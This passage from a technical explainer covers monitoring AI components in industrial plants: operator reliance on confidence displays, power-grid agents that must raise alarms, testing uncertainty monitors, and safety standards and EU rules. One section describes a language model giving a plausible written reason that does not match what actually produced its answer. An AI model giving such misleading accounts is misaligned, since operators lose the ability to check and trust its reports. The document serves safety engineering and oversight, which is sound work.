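An operator can use a confidence score to decide which outputs to doubt, but it doesn't help her find the right answer. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones. Their decisions didn't improve, because they also struggled with the cases where the AI had low confidence. In another experiment the paper describes, hedged wording made people accept fewer answers without making them more accurate.

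Explaining an AI's uncertainty may not help either. In an experiment from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their own decisions from 1 to 7. After wrong AI advice, their average rating was 5.76 with an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, 5.59 with an explanation of its verdict, and 5.70 with neither. The type of explanation had no significant effect on confidence. People were slightly less confident when the AI's certainty was low.

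The format in which an AI shows its confidence can change which errors people catch. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, asked 104 people to choose replies to customers' emails. An AI ranked eight replies to each email and showed its confidence in each reply as either a decimal number or a traffic light. For two of the ten emails, the AI ranked the right reply second.

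In one of these cases, the first two replies scored 0.57 and 0.43, and both had a yellow light. 45 of the 51 people who saw lights answered correctly, compared with only 35 of the 53 who saw numbers. In the other case, the scores were 0.50 and 0.24, so the wrong reply had a yellow light and the right one a red light. This time, 51 of the 53 people who saw numbers answered correctly, compared with 43 of the 51 who saw lights. The colours hid a small difference in the first case and exaggerated a larger one in the second. Two emails are too few to say which format is better in general, and other differences between the emails could also have affected the results.

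People's confidence in their own judgement also affects whether they accept an AI's answer. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered a question before seeing the AI's answer. Those who were least sure of their own answer adopted the AI's answer 81.8 percent of the time, compared with 35.9 percent for those who were most sure. A confident operator may therefore ignore a correct warning, while a new operator may accept a bad recommendation even when the display marks it as uncertain.

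### Power-grid agents that must call for help

An operator needs time to study a problem before taking over. RTE, which runs France's electricity transmission grid, accounted for this in a competition for AI agents that run a simulated grid. The agents reroute power or adjust generation to keep overloaded lines from causing a blackout. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2021 edition, in which agents also had to warn an operator before they failed.

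The researchers represented the operator's attention as a budget of at most 3 units, and no real operator took part. Each alarm used 1 unit and the budget recovered by 1.5 units a day, so an agent with no units left had to wait 16 hours before raising another alarm.

An alarm counted only if it came 10 to 60 minutes before a blackout, and the ideal warning time was 35 minutes. It also had to name one of three regions. The published scores for valid alarms fit the formula

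100 × [1 − ((*t* − 35) / 25)²] × *F*,

where *t* is the warning time in minutes and *F* is 1 for the right region and 0.67 for a wrong one. (The paper prints a version without the square, which doesn't match its own results.) An alarm 20 minutes ahead that named the wrong region therefore scored 43. A blackout without a valid alarm scored −200, and a week without a blackout scored 100. The alarm score made up 30 percent of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest.

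The two best agents each kept the grid running in 16 of 24 simulated weeks. The winner raised a valid alarm before five of its eight blackouts, and the runner-up before four of its eight. Judging by the scores, only one of these nine alarms named the right region. Before the winner's other three blackouts, its best-timed alarm came only ten minutes ahead, too late to count.

The winner raised about 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 in total. Some alarms that were not followed by a blackout may have signalled real dangers that the agent then averted, but an operator would have had to investigate those too.

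Marot and colleagues also tried a simple rule that raised an alarm when one line was out of service and another was overloaded. It gave valid alarms in 14 of 24 scenarios for an agent that never acted, but in only 10 for one that tried to fix problems. Simulating the loss of further lines raised these numbers to 21 and 13. The rule worked less well for the active agent because it could relieve some overloads itself, so alarms about them wasted the budget. A monitor for an AI controller therefore has to predict whether the controller will fix a problem, as well as detect the problem.

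In the 2023 edition of the competition, agents had to raise an alert if they expected to be unable to handle the loss of a power line in the next hour. The default rewards in RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* show how scoring can encourage honest warnings, although the competition used a separate scoring class.

| After a line is lost | Alert raised | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Blackout | 2 | −10 |
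| No blackout | −1 | 1 |

If *p* is the probability of a blackout after the line is lost, the average reward is 3*p* − 1 for an alert and 1 − 11*p* for silence, so an alert is worthwhile when *p* is above 1/7, or about 14 percent. This is the same kind of threshold as in Chow's rule, and it is low because the penalty for an unannounced blackout is large.

According to RTE (2023), alerts counted for 25 percent of the competition score, running the grid for 60 percent and using renewable energy for 15 percent. Artelys, whose agent won, reports the results in *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024). The agent scored 61.13 for alerts, compared with 48.97 and 46.55 for the next two, and won by 64.96 to 64.11 overall. With the runner-up's alert score, it would have scored about 61.9 overall and lost. Artelys still considers designing the operator's interface probably the most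 important problem to solve before such agents enter control rooms.

### Written reasons from language models

A language-model assistant can generate a fluent reason for every answer, but nothing guarantees that the reason matches what produced the answer. Suppose an assistant recommends closing a valve because the pressure is rising, when it actually copied the recommendation from an old maintenance note in its prompt. The operator checks the gauge, sees that the pressure is rising, and accepts the recommendation without learning that it came from the note.

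Kim's tests with the chip-etching data showed that notes like this can change an answer. If the written reason cited only the sensor readings, the operator would not see that a note had influenced the answer.

People may find such reasons convincing anyway. The healthcare news site DHInsights reports on a *Nature Medicine* study in which doctors and lay people judged photographs of skin conditions. Explanations written by a language model strongly influenced the lay participants, even when the explanations were wrong.

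Marking the doubtful parts of a written answer doesn't reliably solve this. In a large experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that uncertainty marks on individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more often without helping them spot its errors. Marks on the relations within an answer led people to click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they relied on the marks instead.

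An engineer can test a written reason much as she would test a heatmap, by changing the evidence it cites. If the assistant still recommends closing the valve when the prompt is changed to show normal pressure, the pressure probably didn't decide the answer. She can also remove the maintenance note and ask again. These tests are not conclusive, because an answer may rest on several pieces of evidence, any one of which would be enough. During operation, it is safer to treat the written reason as a list of things to check, with each item linked to the original reading or procedure.

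### Choosing what to show and when

The display should direct the operator to evidence from outside the model. If the verdict on a housing is doubtful, the display could circle the suspicious area for the inspector to examine under the lamp and give the calibrated error rate for similar verdicts. If a temperature estimate is doubtful, it could show the reading from the nearest independent thermometer.

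The wording of the error rate can also matter. In a medical experiment, emphasising the AI's risk of error instead of its accuracy made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions. Engineers should test the exact display with operators, since both colours and numbers misled some people in the email experiment.

An operator can easily miss one flag among hundreds, most of them false. The plant can limit the number of flags, as the attention budget does in the grid competition, but it should base the limit on how many cases operators can investigate. Once the limit is reached, further doubtful outputs should go to an automatic fallback. Otherwise, the monitor would accept them because the operator was busy.

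Evidence conflicts on whether people should see the AI's verdict before or after they make their own judgement. Cabitza found higher diagnostic accuracy when people saw the AI's advice first. But *AI, Take the Wheel* cites research that found less over-reliance when people had to engage with an explanation before deciding. Where there is time, a plant could ask inspectors to judge a random sample of housings before they see the AI's verdict. This would also show how well they inspect without the AI.

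### Checking that operators still catch errors

The most direct way to check whether an operator catches wrong outputs is to add cases with known answers to the operator's queue. The plant could insert photographs of cracked housings with a false "pass" verdict and record how often the inspector overrules that verdict. The plant also needs to insert cases with correct verdicts, because an inspector who rejects everything would catch every planted error. The software must remove the planted cases afterwards so that they don't affect production.

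The planted errors should be plausible. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment with six breast radiologists in which researchers changed 30 percent of the AI's recommendations by one category, enough to make them wrong but not obviously so. An industrial plant should use a much lower rate, because frequent errors make people more alert than they would be in normal work. In the earlier example, where 45 of 540 daily flags are real errors, adding five more would hardly change what the inspector sees.

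After 20 working days, the plant would have 100 planted errors. If the inspectors catch 90, the 95 percent confidence interval for their true catch rate is about 82 to 95 percent. With only 20 planted errors and 18 caught, the interval would be about 68 to 99 percent. A plant that relies on its operators for legally required human oversight needs figures like these, because a signature on each decision doesn't show that anyone checked it.

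If inspectors review outputs faster and accept more of them between tests, they may be starting to rely too much on the AI. The same changes could also mean that the AI has improved, so the plant should recheck a sample of the accepted outputs before retraining anyone. If inspectors are missing planted errors, a shorter queue or a second measurement may help more than another reminder to be careful.

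## Testing the monitor and meeting safety rules

A monitor can be wrong in ways that tests of the AI component don't show, so engineers need to test it separately. The results determine how far a plant can rely on it. Where people could get hurt, safety standards and laws add conditions that a good test result alone can't satisfy.

### Choosing the test cases

The test should use machines and production lots that were not used for training, calibration or choosing thresholds. The number of machines matters as much as the number of photographs. Suppose the camera's monitor catches 95 percent of wrong verdicts on nine production lines out of ten, but only 20 percent on the tenth, where the lamp flickers. An engineer who tests it on one random line will probably report 95 percent, however many photographs she takes. Even if she tests ten random lines and the monitor does well on all of them,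 she can be 95 percent confident only that it does poorly on no more than 26 percent of all such lines. To bring that limit below 10 percent, she would need to test 29 lines and find that the monitor does well on every one.

The most detailed official guidance on such tests is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. The Bureau of Indian Standards published an identical text as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The guidance starts from the plant's hazard analysis. Every hazard needs test cases covering the reasonable variations of the situations that cause it, with enough data for each. Small changes to the input should not change the result.

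For the camera, four kinds of crack, three kinds of lighting and two foundries make 24 combinations. Twelve well-chosen combinations include every pair of conditions, such as a hairline crack with glare. Testing pairs is useful because some errors occur only when two conditions coincide, like the wrong verdicts on cracked housings in grey trays.

TR 5469 also suggests including more test cases of the rare events that would do the most harm. To calculate an overall miss rate, the engineer then has to weight each type of case by how often it occurs in the plant. Suppose overheating makes up half of the test cases but 1 in 10,000 real ones, and the monitor misses errors in 5 percent of the overheating cases and 0.1 percent of the others. The average miss rate would be 2.55 percent in the test but about 0.1 percent in the plant.

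### Creating faults on purpose

Most plants have too few recorded faults for a test, so engineers add simulated faults to data from normal operation. They can freeze a thermometer's reading for an hour, make it drift slowly, delay it, or swap the readings of two sensors. They then run the AI component on the altered data and check whether its output becomes wrong.

Unless the test checks whether each sensor fault made the AI's output defective, it measures how well the monitor detects sensor faults rather than output errors. Suppose an engineer freezes a reading 400 times, and this makes the output defective in 150 cases. The monitor flags 200 of the 400 cases, including 120 of the defective outputs, so it has caught 80 percent of the errors. The other 80 flags are false because those outputs were not defective, although they might help the maintenance team find frozen sensors.

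Replaying stored data can't show how a control loop would respond to a fault. If a thermometer sticks at 195 °C and the set-point is 200 °C, the controller keeps adding heat, and the vessel reaches temperatures that the stored data don't contain. The engineer therefore needs a simulated plant, preferably connected to the real controller. According to TR 5469, engineers can use simulation to test combinations of faults that would be impossible or dangerous to create in reality, but they must first validate the simulator. Physical tests are still needed for effects that are hard to simulate, such as hardware delays in a feedback loop.

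Other tests leave fault types out of training, one at a time. Leaving out whole families of faults is better, because a monitor trained on large bearing cracks may recognise small ones but not a shortage of oil. The engineer must also set the threshold before she looks at the held-out faults, which Jalayer and colleagues did not do when they cut their false flags to 1.8 percent.

### Late answers and silent running

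A monitor that learns from laboratory results should receive them with the same delay in the test as in the plant. If a tool finishes a wafer every ten minutes and each result takes six hours, the results for the last 36 wafers are always missing. The test software should hide each measurement until the laboratory would have reported it. Otherwise, the monitor will seem to react to a chamber cleaning six hours sooner than it could in the plant.

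The next step is silent running, in which the monitor receives live data and logs its flags, but nothing in the plant responds to them. This works well for measuring false flags because sound outputs are plentiful. The trial should include a maintenance stop, a change of product and a restart, since these are likely to cause bursts of flags. It helps to count bursts as well as single flags, because a technician can fix a smear on the lens that causes 300 false flags in one afternoon with a single visit, but would need many visits to deal with 300 flags spread over a month.

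Measuring missed errors takes longer. If the camera gets 50 housings wrong a day and inspectors check every housing, they find 300 errors in six days. A monitor that catches 270 of them has a true catch rate between about 86 and 93 percent. With 5 errors a day, the same trial takes two months. If an error happens twice a year, silent running provides almost no evidence about it, and the plant has to rely on injected faults.

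If the AI component is silent too, the trial never includes the conditions that its actions would create. Cautious operators could therefore run the trial in two stages, first with the conventional controller running the process, then with the AI component running it within narrow limits. The monitor stays silent during the second stage, and the existing safeguards handle any trouble.

### Measures that matter

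Researchers often report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen defective output gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen sound one. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. But AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no plant could use.

The table compares two hypothetical monitors on 10,000 outputs, 50 of which are wrong. Monitor A ranks 80 percent of the errors as more suspicious than every correct output and ranks the rest at random. Monitor B ranks every error among the most suspicious fifth of the correct outputs.

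| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Errors caught with about 100 false flags | 40 of 50 | 2 or 3 of 50 |
| Errors caught with about 2,000 false flags | 42 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

A plant that can review 100 false flags a day should choose A, but AUROC does not show this. The engineer should decide how many false flags the plant can handle, set the threshold to match, and then compare missed errors. AUROC also stays the same when errors become rarer, even though a smaller share of the flags then point to real errors. Adding large, obvious faults to the test can easily inflate it.

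For a process that changes over time, the monitor also has to react within the time between the first defective output and harm, minus the time the fallback needs. If a vessel would overheat ten minutes after the first defective output and cooling it takes four minutes, the monitor has six minutes to react.

An average detection time can hide missed faults. Suppose a monitor flags five of ten faults after 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 minutes and misses the other five. Its average of 1.8 minutes is well under the six-minute deadline, even though it missed half the faults. The share of faults flagged before the deadline is a better measure.

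Waiting for several flags in a row reduces false alarms but delays real ones. If a monitor checks once a minute and flags 1 percent of sound outputs independently, the chance of three false flags in a row is one in a million, and waiting for the third flag adds two minutes. In practice false flags come in bursts, so the benefit is smaller.

### How long a statistical proof takes

If a system fails dangerously at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, the chance of seeing no failure in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*). For 95 percent confidence that the rate is below *λ*, this chance must be at most 5 percent, so

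*T* = −ln(0.05) / *λ* ≈ 3 / *λ*.

To show fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, a plant needs about 3 million hours without a failure, or about 340 years with one unit.

The main functional-safety standard, IEC 61508, divides safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SIL). It defines the levels by failure rate per hour for functions that work continuously or often, and by chance of failure per demand for those needed no more than once a year. The table shows how much failure-free operation testing alone would have to demonstrate for the first three levels.

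| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Evidence needed | Failures per demand | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | below 1 in 100,000 | 34 years | below 1 in 10 | 29 demands |
| SIL 2 | below 1 in 1 million | 340 years | below 1 in 100 | 299 demands |
| SIL 3 | below 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years | below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 demands |

A thousand identical units could collect 3 million hours in four months, if they all ran under the same range of conditions as the plant in question. A single failure raises the requirement to 4.7 million hours. A system that meets the limit by only a small margin will usually fail at least once in the first 3 million hours. If its true failure rate is half the limit, it has a 22 percent chance of completing them without a failure.

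In principle, every change to the model also restarts the count of testing time. The cooling controller that Luo and colleagues tested was retrained daily, so testing one version would have required running 125,000 copies for a day.

With ordinary software, engineers don't depend on such tests alone. They also write down what each part must do, trace every requirement to the code, and review it. TR 5469 explains that this is difficult with machine learning because the training data take the place of a written specification, so there are no separate requirements to trace. It proposes a statistical bound on the error rate instead, but the bound holds only if the test data are similar enough to the data the system receives in operation.

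### Why independent safeguards help

Several modest safeguards can do what a single one can't. Suppose an AI component produces a dangerous output once in 1,000 hours, the monitor misses one in ten of these, and a separate high-temperature trip fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, harm occurs at a rate of

1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in 1 million hours.

For 95 percent confidence in all three claims together, each needs about 98.3 percent. That takes 4,100 hours without a dangerous output, 39 dangerous outputs in a row caught by the monitor, and 408 successful tests of the trip. Testing the three claims separately takes less than a year, compared with 340 years for testing the whole system as one unit.

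Multiplying the failure probabilities is valid only if the monitor and the trip fail independently. Suppose that in 1 percent of the dangerous cases a shared fault, such as a frozen thermometer, causes both to fail. The rate of harm then rises from 1 to about 11 per million hours. Nearly all of that harm comes from the shared fault, so making the monitor ten times better would hardly reduce it.

An uncertainty estimate usually shares many possible causes of failure with the AI component it checks. A monitor trained on the same photographs learns from the same mislabelled cracks, and one that uses the same camera is affected by the same glare. Both may depend on the same resizing software, run on the same computer, which can freeze, or rely on the same engineer's assumption. TR 5469 allows an AI-based monitor but says engineers should justify its independence. To make redundant models more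 different, it suggests using separate teams, labelling rules, training data, sensors and hardware. It also warns that comparing two models trained on the same data probably won't reveal situations missing from that data.

Engineers can measure part of the dependence between two models by comparing how often both are wrong with how often both would be wrong if their errors were independent. In Kim's test on the simulated chemical plant, the language models and the statistical classifier were both wrong 76 times, whereas independent errors would have coincided about 62 times. This comparison can't detect a shared fault that never occurred in the test, so engineers should also disable each shared sensor, program and power supply in turn.

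The strongest independent safeguard is often a simple device, such as a thermostat with its own sensor that cuts the heating at 90 °C. It shares no data with the AI component, and its designers can test it with ordinary methods. But the AI component can still undermine it by triggering it too often. A dangerous output every 1,000 hours means almost nine demands a year on the thermostat, while the per-demand failure figures in IEC 61508 assume no more than one. A monitor that catches 90 percent of these outputs reduces the demands to about 0.9 a year. The safety argument then depends on the monitor, even though the thermostat is the final safeguard.

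### The functional-safety standards in December 2026

IEC 61508 is a standard, not a law, and companies follow it because a contract, an insurer or a regulator expects them to. The IEC still lists the second edition, from April 2010, as the published one. That edition contains little guidance on machine learning. Its software part mentions AI as a way of correcting faults and marks it "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards.

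A third edition of the standard is close. Voting on Part 1, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026. The new edition clarifies how the standard applies to AI. Part 2, on hardware, adds requirements for diagnostic functions and common-cause failures, which are also a monitor's weak points.

A draft of Part 1 that the British standards body BSI opened for comment uses the three technology classes from TR 5469. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing standards, such as a simple linear formula. Class II covers AI for which existing standards are not enough, but additional methods can reduce the risk sufficiently. Class III covers AI for which no known methods would do so. The draft covers Class I, and covers Class II only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. A safety integrity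 level can still apply to the hardware that runs a Class III model, but it is not evidence about the model's outputs.

TS 22440 is meant to turn the ideas of TR 5469 into requirements. The German standards institute DIN writes in *Artificial intelligence* that Part 1 covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and AI used to design safety functions. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed its comment period in April 2026. TR 5469 remains current, but it is a technical report with only information and recommendations, so a company can't be certified against it.

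The report also sorts AI by how it is used:

| Usage level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Makes automatic decisions inside a safety function | A learned monitor that triggers an emergency stop |
| A2 | Supports a safety function without deciding | A learned diagnosis of a safety valve |
| B1, B2 | Helps to develop a safety function | A tool that proposes test cases |
| C | Sits outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A set-point optimiser that changes how often the trip has to act |
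| D | Can't affect the safety function | An inspection camera on a separate network |

The example for level C follows a case in the report, and the others are illustrations. Most of the monitors described so far would belong at level C or D. For levels A1 to C, the report covers only models that stop learning before they go into use. An interval that adjusts after every measurement would be hard to fit into that scheme, so a plant might have to approve each recalibration as a change.

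### What European law requires

The EU AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed those duties and changed how the law treats machinery. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case. The table shows the rules as of December 2026.

| AI component | Main rules | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
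| Safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | AI Act, high-risk duties | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of products such as pressure equipment, if the product needs outside assessment | AI Act, high-risk duties | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component of machinery, including software | Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027, with AI-specific duties to follow |
| Inspection camera, soft sensor or energy optimiser with no safety role | No high-risk duties in most cases | – |

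The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the first two dates, and the National Law Review confirms that critical infrastructure is among the systems with the 2027 date. Whether a model counts as a safety component depends on its role in the plant. A model that sets a pump's speed to save electricity is probably not a safety component, while one that closes a valve to prevent a burst pipe probably is. A monitor can also become a safety component once a plant relies on it to protect people.

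The Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no number. The supplier's instructions must state the level and how it was measured. The system must be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output, and people must be able to oversee it, override it and stop it. The people overseeing it must also be made aware of the tendency to trust automation too much. The Act mentions backup or fail-safe plans only as one possible way to make a system robust.

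None of these duties requires an uncertainty score or a heatmap. The instructions must cover, "where applicable", features that help to explain an output, so a supplier doesn't have to build such features in every case. A separate article gives people affected by some high-risk decisions a right to an explanation, but it excludes critical infrastructure.

The original AI Act would have required machines with high-risk AI to meet both the Act and the Machinery Regulation. According to an explanatory memorandum published by the Northern Ireland Assembly, the AI requirements will instead become part of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the European Commission adopts. The legal commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* lists the duties these acts must carry over, including those on accuracy, transparency, oversight, quality management,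 logs and the reporting of serious incidents.

The testing company Intertek stresses in *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* that the date the Machinery Regulation starts to apply has not changed. That leaves a period in which the regulation applies but the new AI requirements may not. The French occupational-safety body EUROGIP says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that, until those requirements apply, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply. The trade-union federation industriAll Europe opposed the change and said that both it and a looser definition of "safety components" weaken protection for workers.

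The Machinery Regulation requires machines with "self-evolving behaviour" to stay within their defined task and space of movement and to be correctable at any time. Software that performs a safety function must allow data on its safety-related decisions to be recorded, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year. Safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning need assessment by an outside body. The wording is less clear on whether a model trained once and then frozen counts as self-evolving.

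The regulation also comes closest to requiring an explanation. Where relevant, such a machine has to tell operators in an understandable way "what it is going to do and why". But this is a rule about ergonomics, and a machine could satisfy it with a message such as "slowing down because a person is near". The rule doesn't require a test of whether the stated reason determined the model's decision.

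### Guidance from security agencies

In December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies published principles for AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical processes. They recommend that plants understand the risks of AI, check that each use is worth those risks, set up rules and tests for AI, and keep human oversight and fail-safes. The principles are not binding, although a regulator or customer could ask a plant to follow them.

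Its advice, for example on false alarms and manual skills, is more specific to factories than the AI Act's duties. However, it contains no error rates or test sizes, so an engineer who followed all of it still might not know whether 39 test cases are enough.

### Can an uncertainty score be a safety function?

None of these texts accepts an uncertainty score or an explanation as a safety function by itself. TR 5469 comes closest, describing monitors that switch to a conventional backup when they detect a problem. It lists ensembles, dropout and uncertainty wrappers among the possible signals, but warns that confidence scores can be too high and need careful calibration. An engineer would have to build the safety argument for the monitor, switch and backup together.

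The report gives explanations a smaller role, recommending heatmaps and similar methods for finding faults during development and investigating incidents. It notes that an explanation taken from the middle layers of a network isn't enough to show that the network behaves safely, because other layers may do something it doesn't explain.

The two fields work with very different error rates. A soft sensor that gives an estimate every minute produces 60 million estimates in a million hours. If every wrong estimate were dangerous, a limit of one dangerous failure per million hours would allow one error in 60 million estimates. The best bound in the Fraunhofer traffic-sign study was a 0.72 percent chance of error, which allows about 26 errors in 60 hours at one estimate per minute. Many errors do no harm in a slow process, and the true error rate may be well below the bound, but neither fact makes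 up for a difference of more than five orders of magnitude.

Groß and colleagues point out that safety engineers normally estimate failure probabilities while designing a system, whereas an uncertainty score is calculated for each output during operation. To use such a score in a safety case, engineers would have to show at the design stage how often it will be low when the output is dangerous, and they would face the same limits as with any other failure rate.

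Adjusting the threshold to the situation, as in the convoy simulation, also needs care. Groß and colleagues cite a rule from the car industry's safety standard against dividing situations so finely that each one seems to need less protection. A cooling plant could make the same mistake by dividing mild nights into 50 types.

For now, it is usually more practical to claim no safety credit for the score. The plant can use the score to prevent scrap and reduce how often the trip has to act, while relying on the trip itself to protect people. Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering*, ask for quantified uncertainty alongside validation, traceability and monitoring throughout a system's life, which fits this supporting role. The engineer still has to count how often the trip acts, because a rising number would mean the AI component or its monitor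 has become worse than assumed in the safety case.
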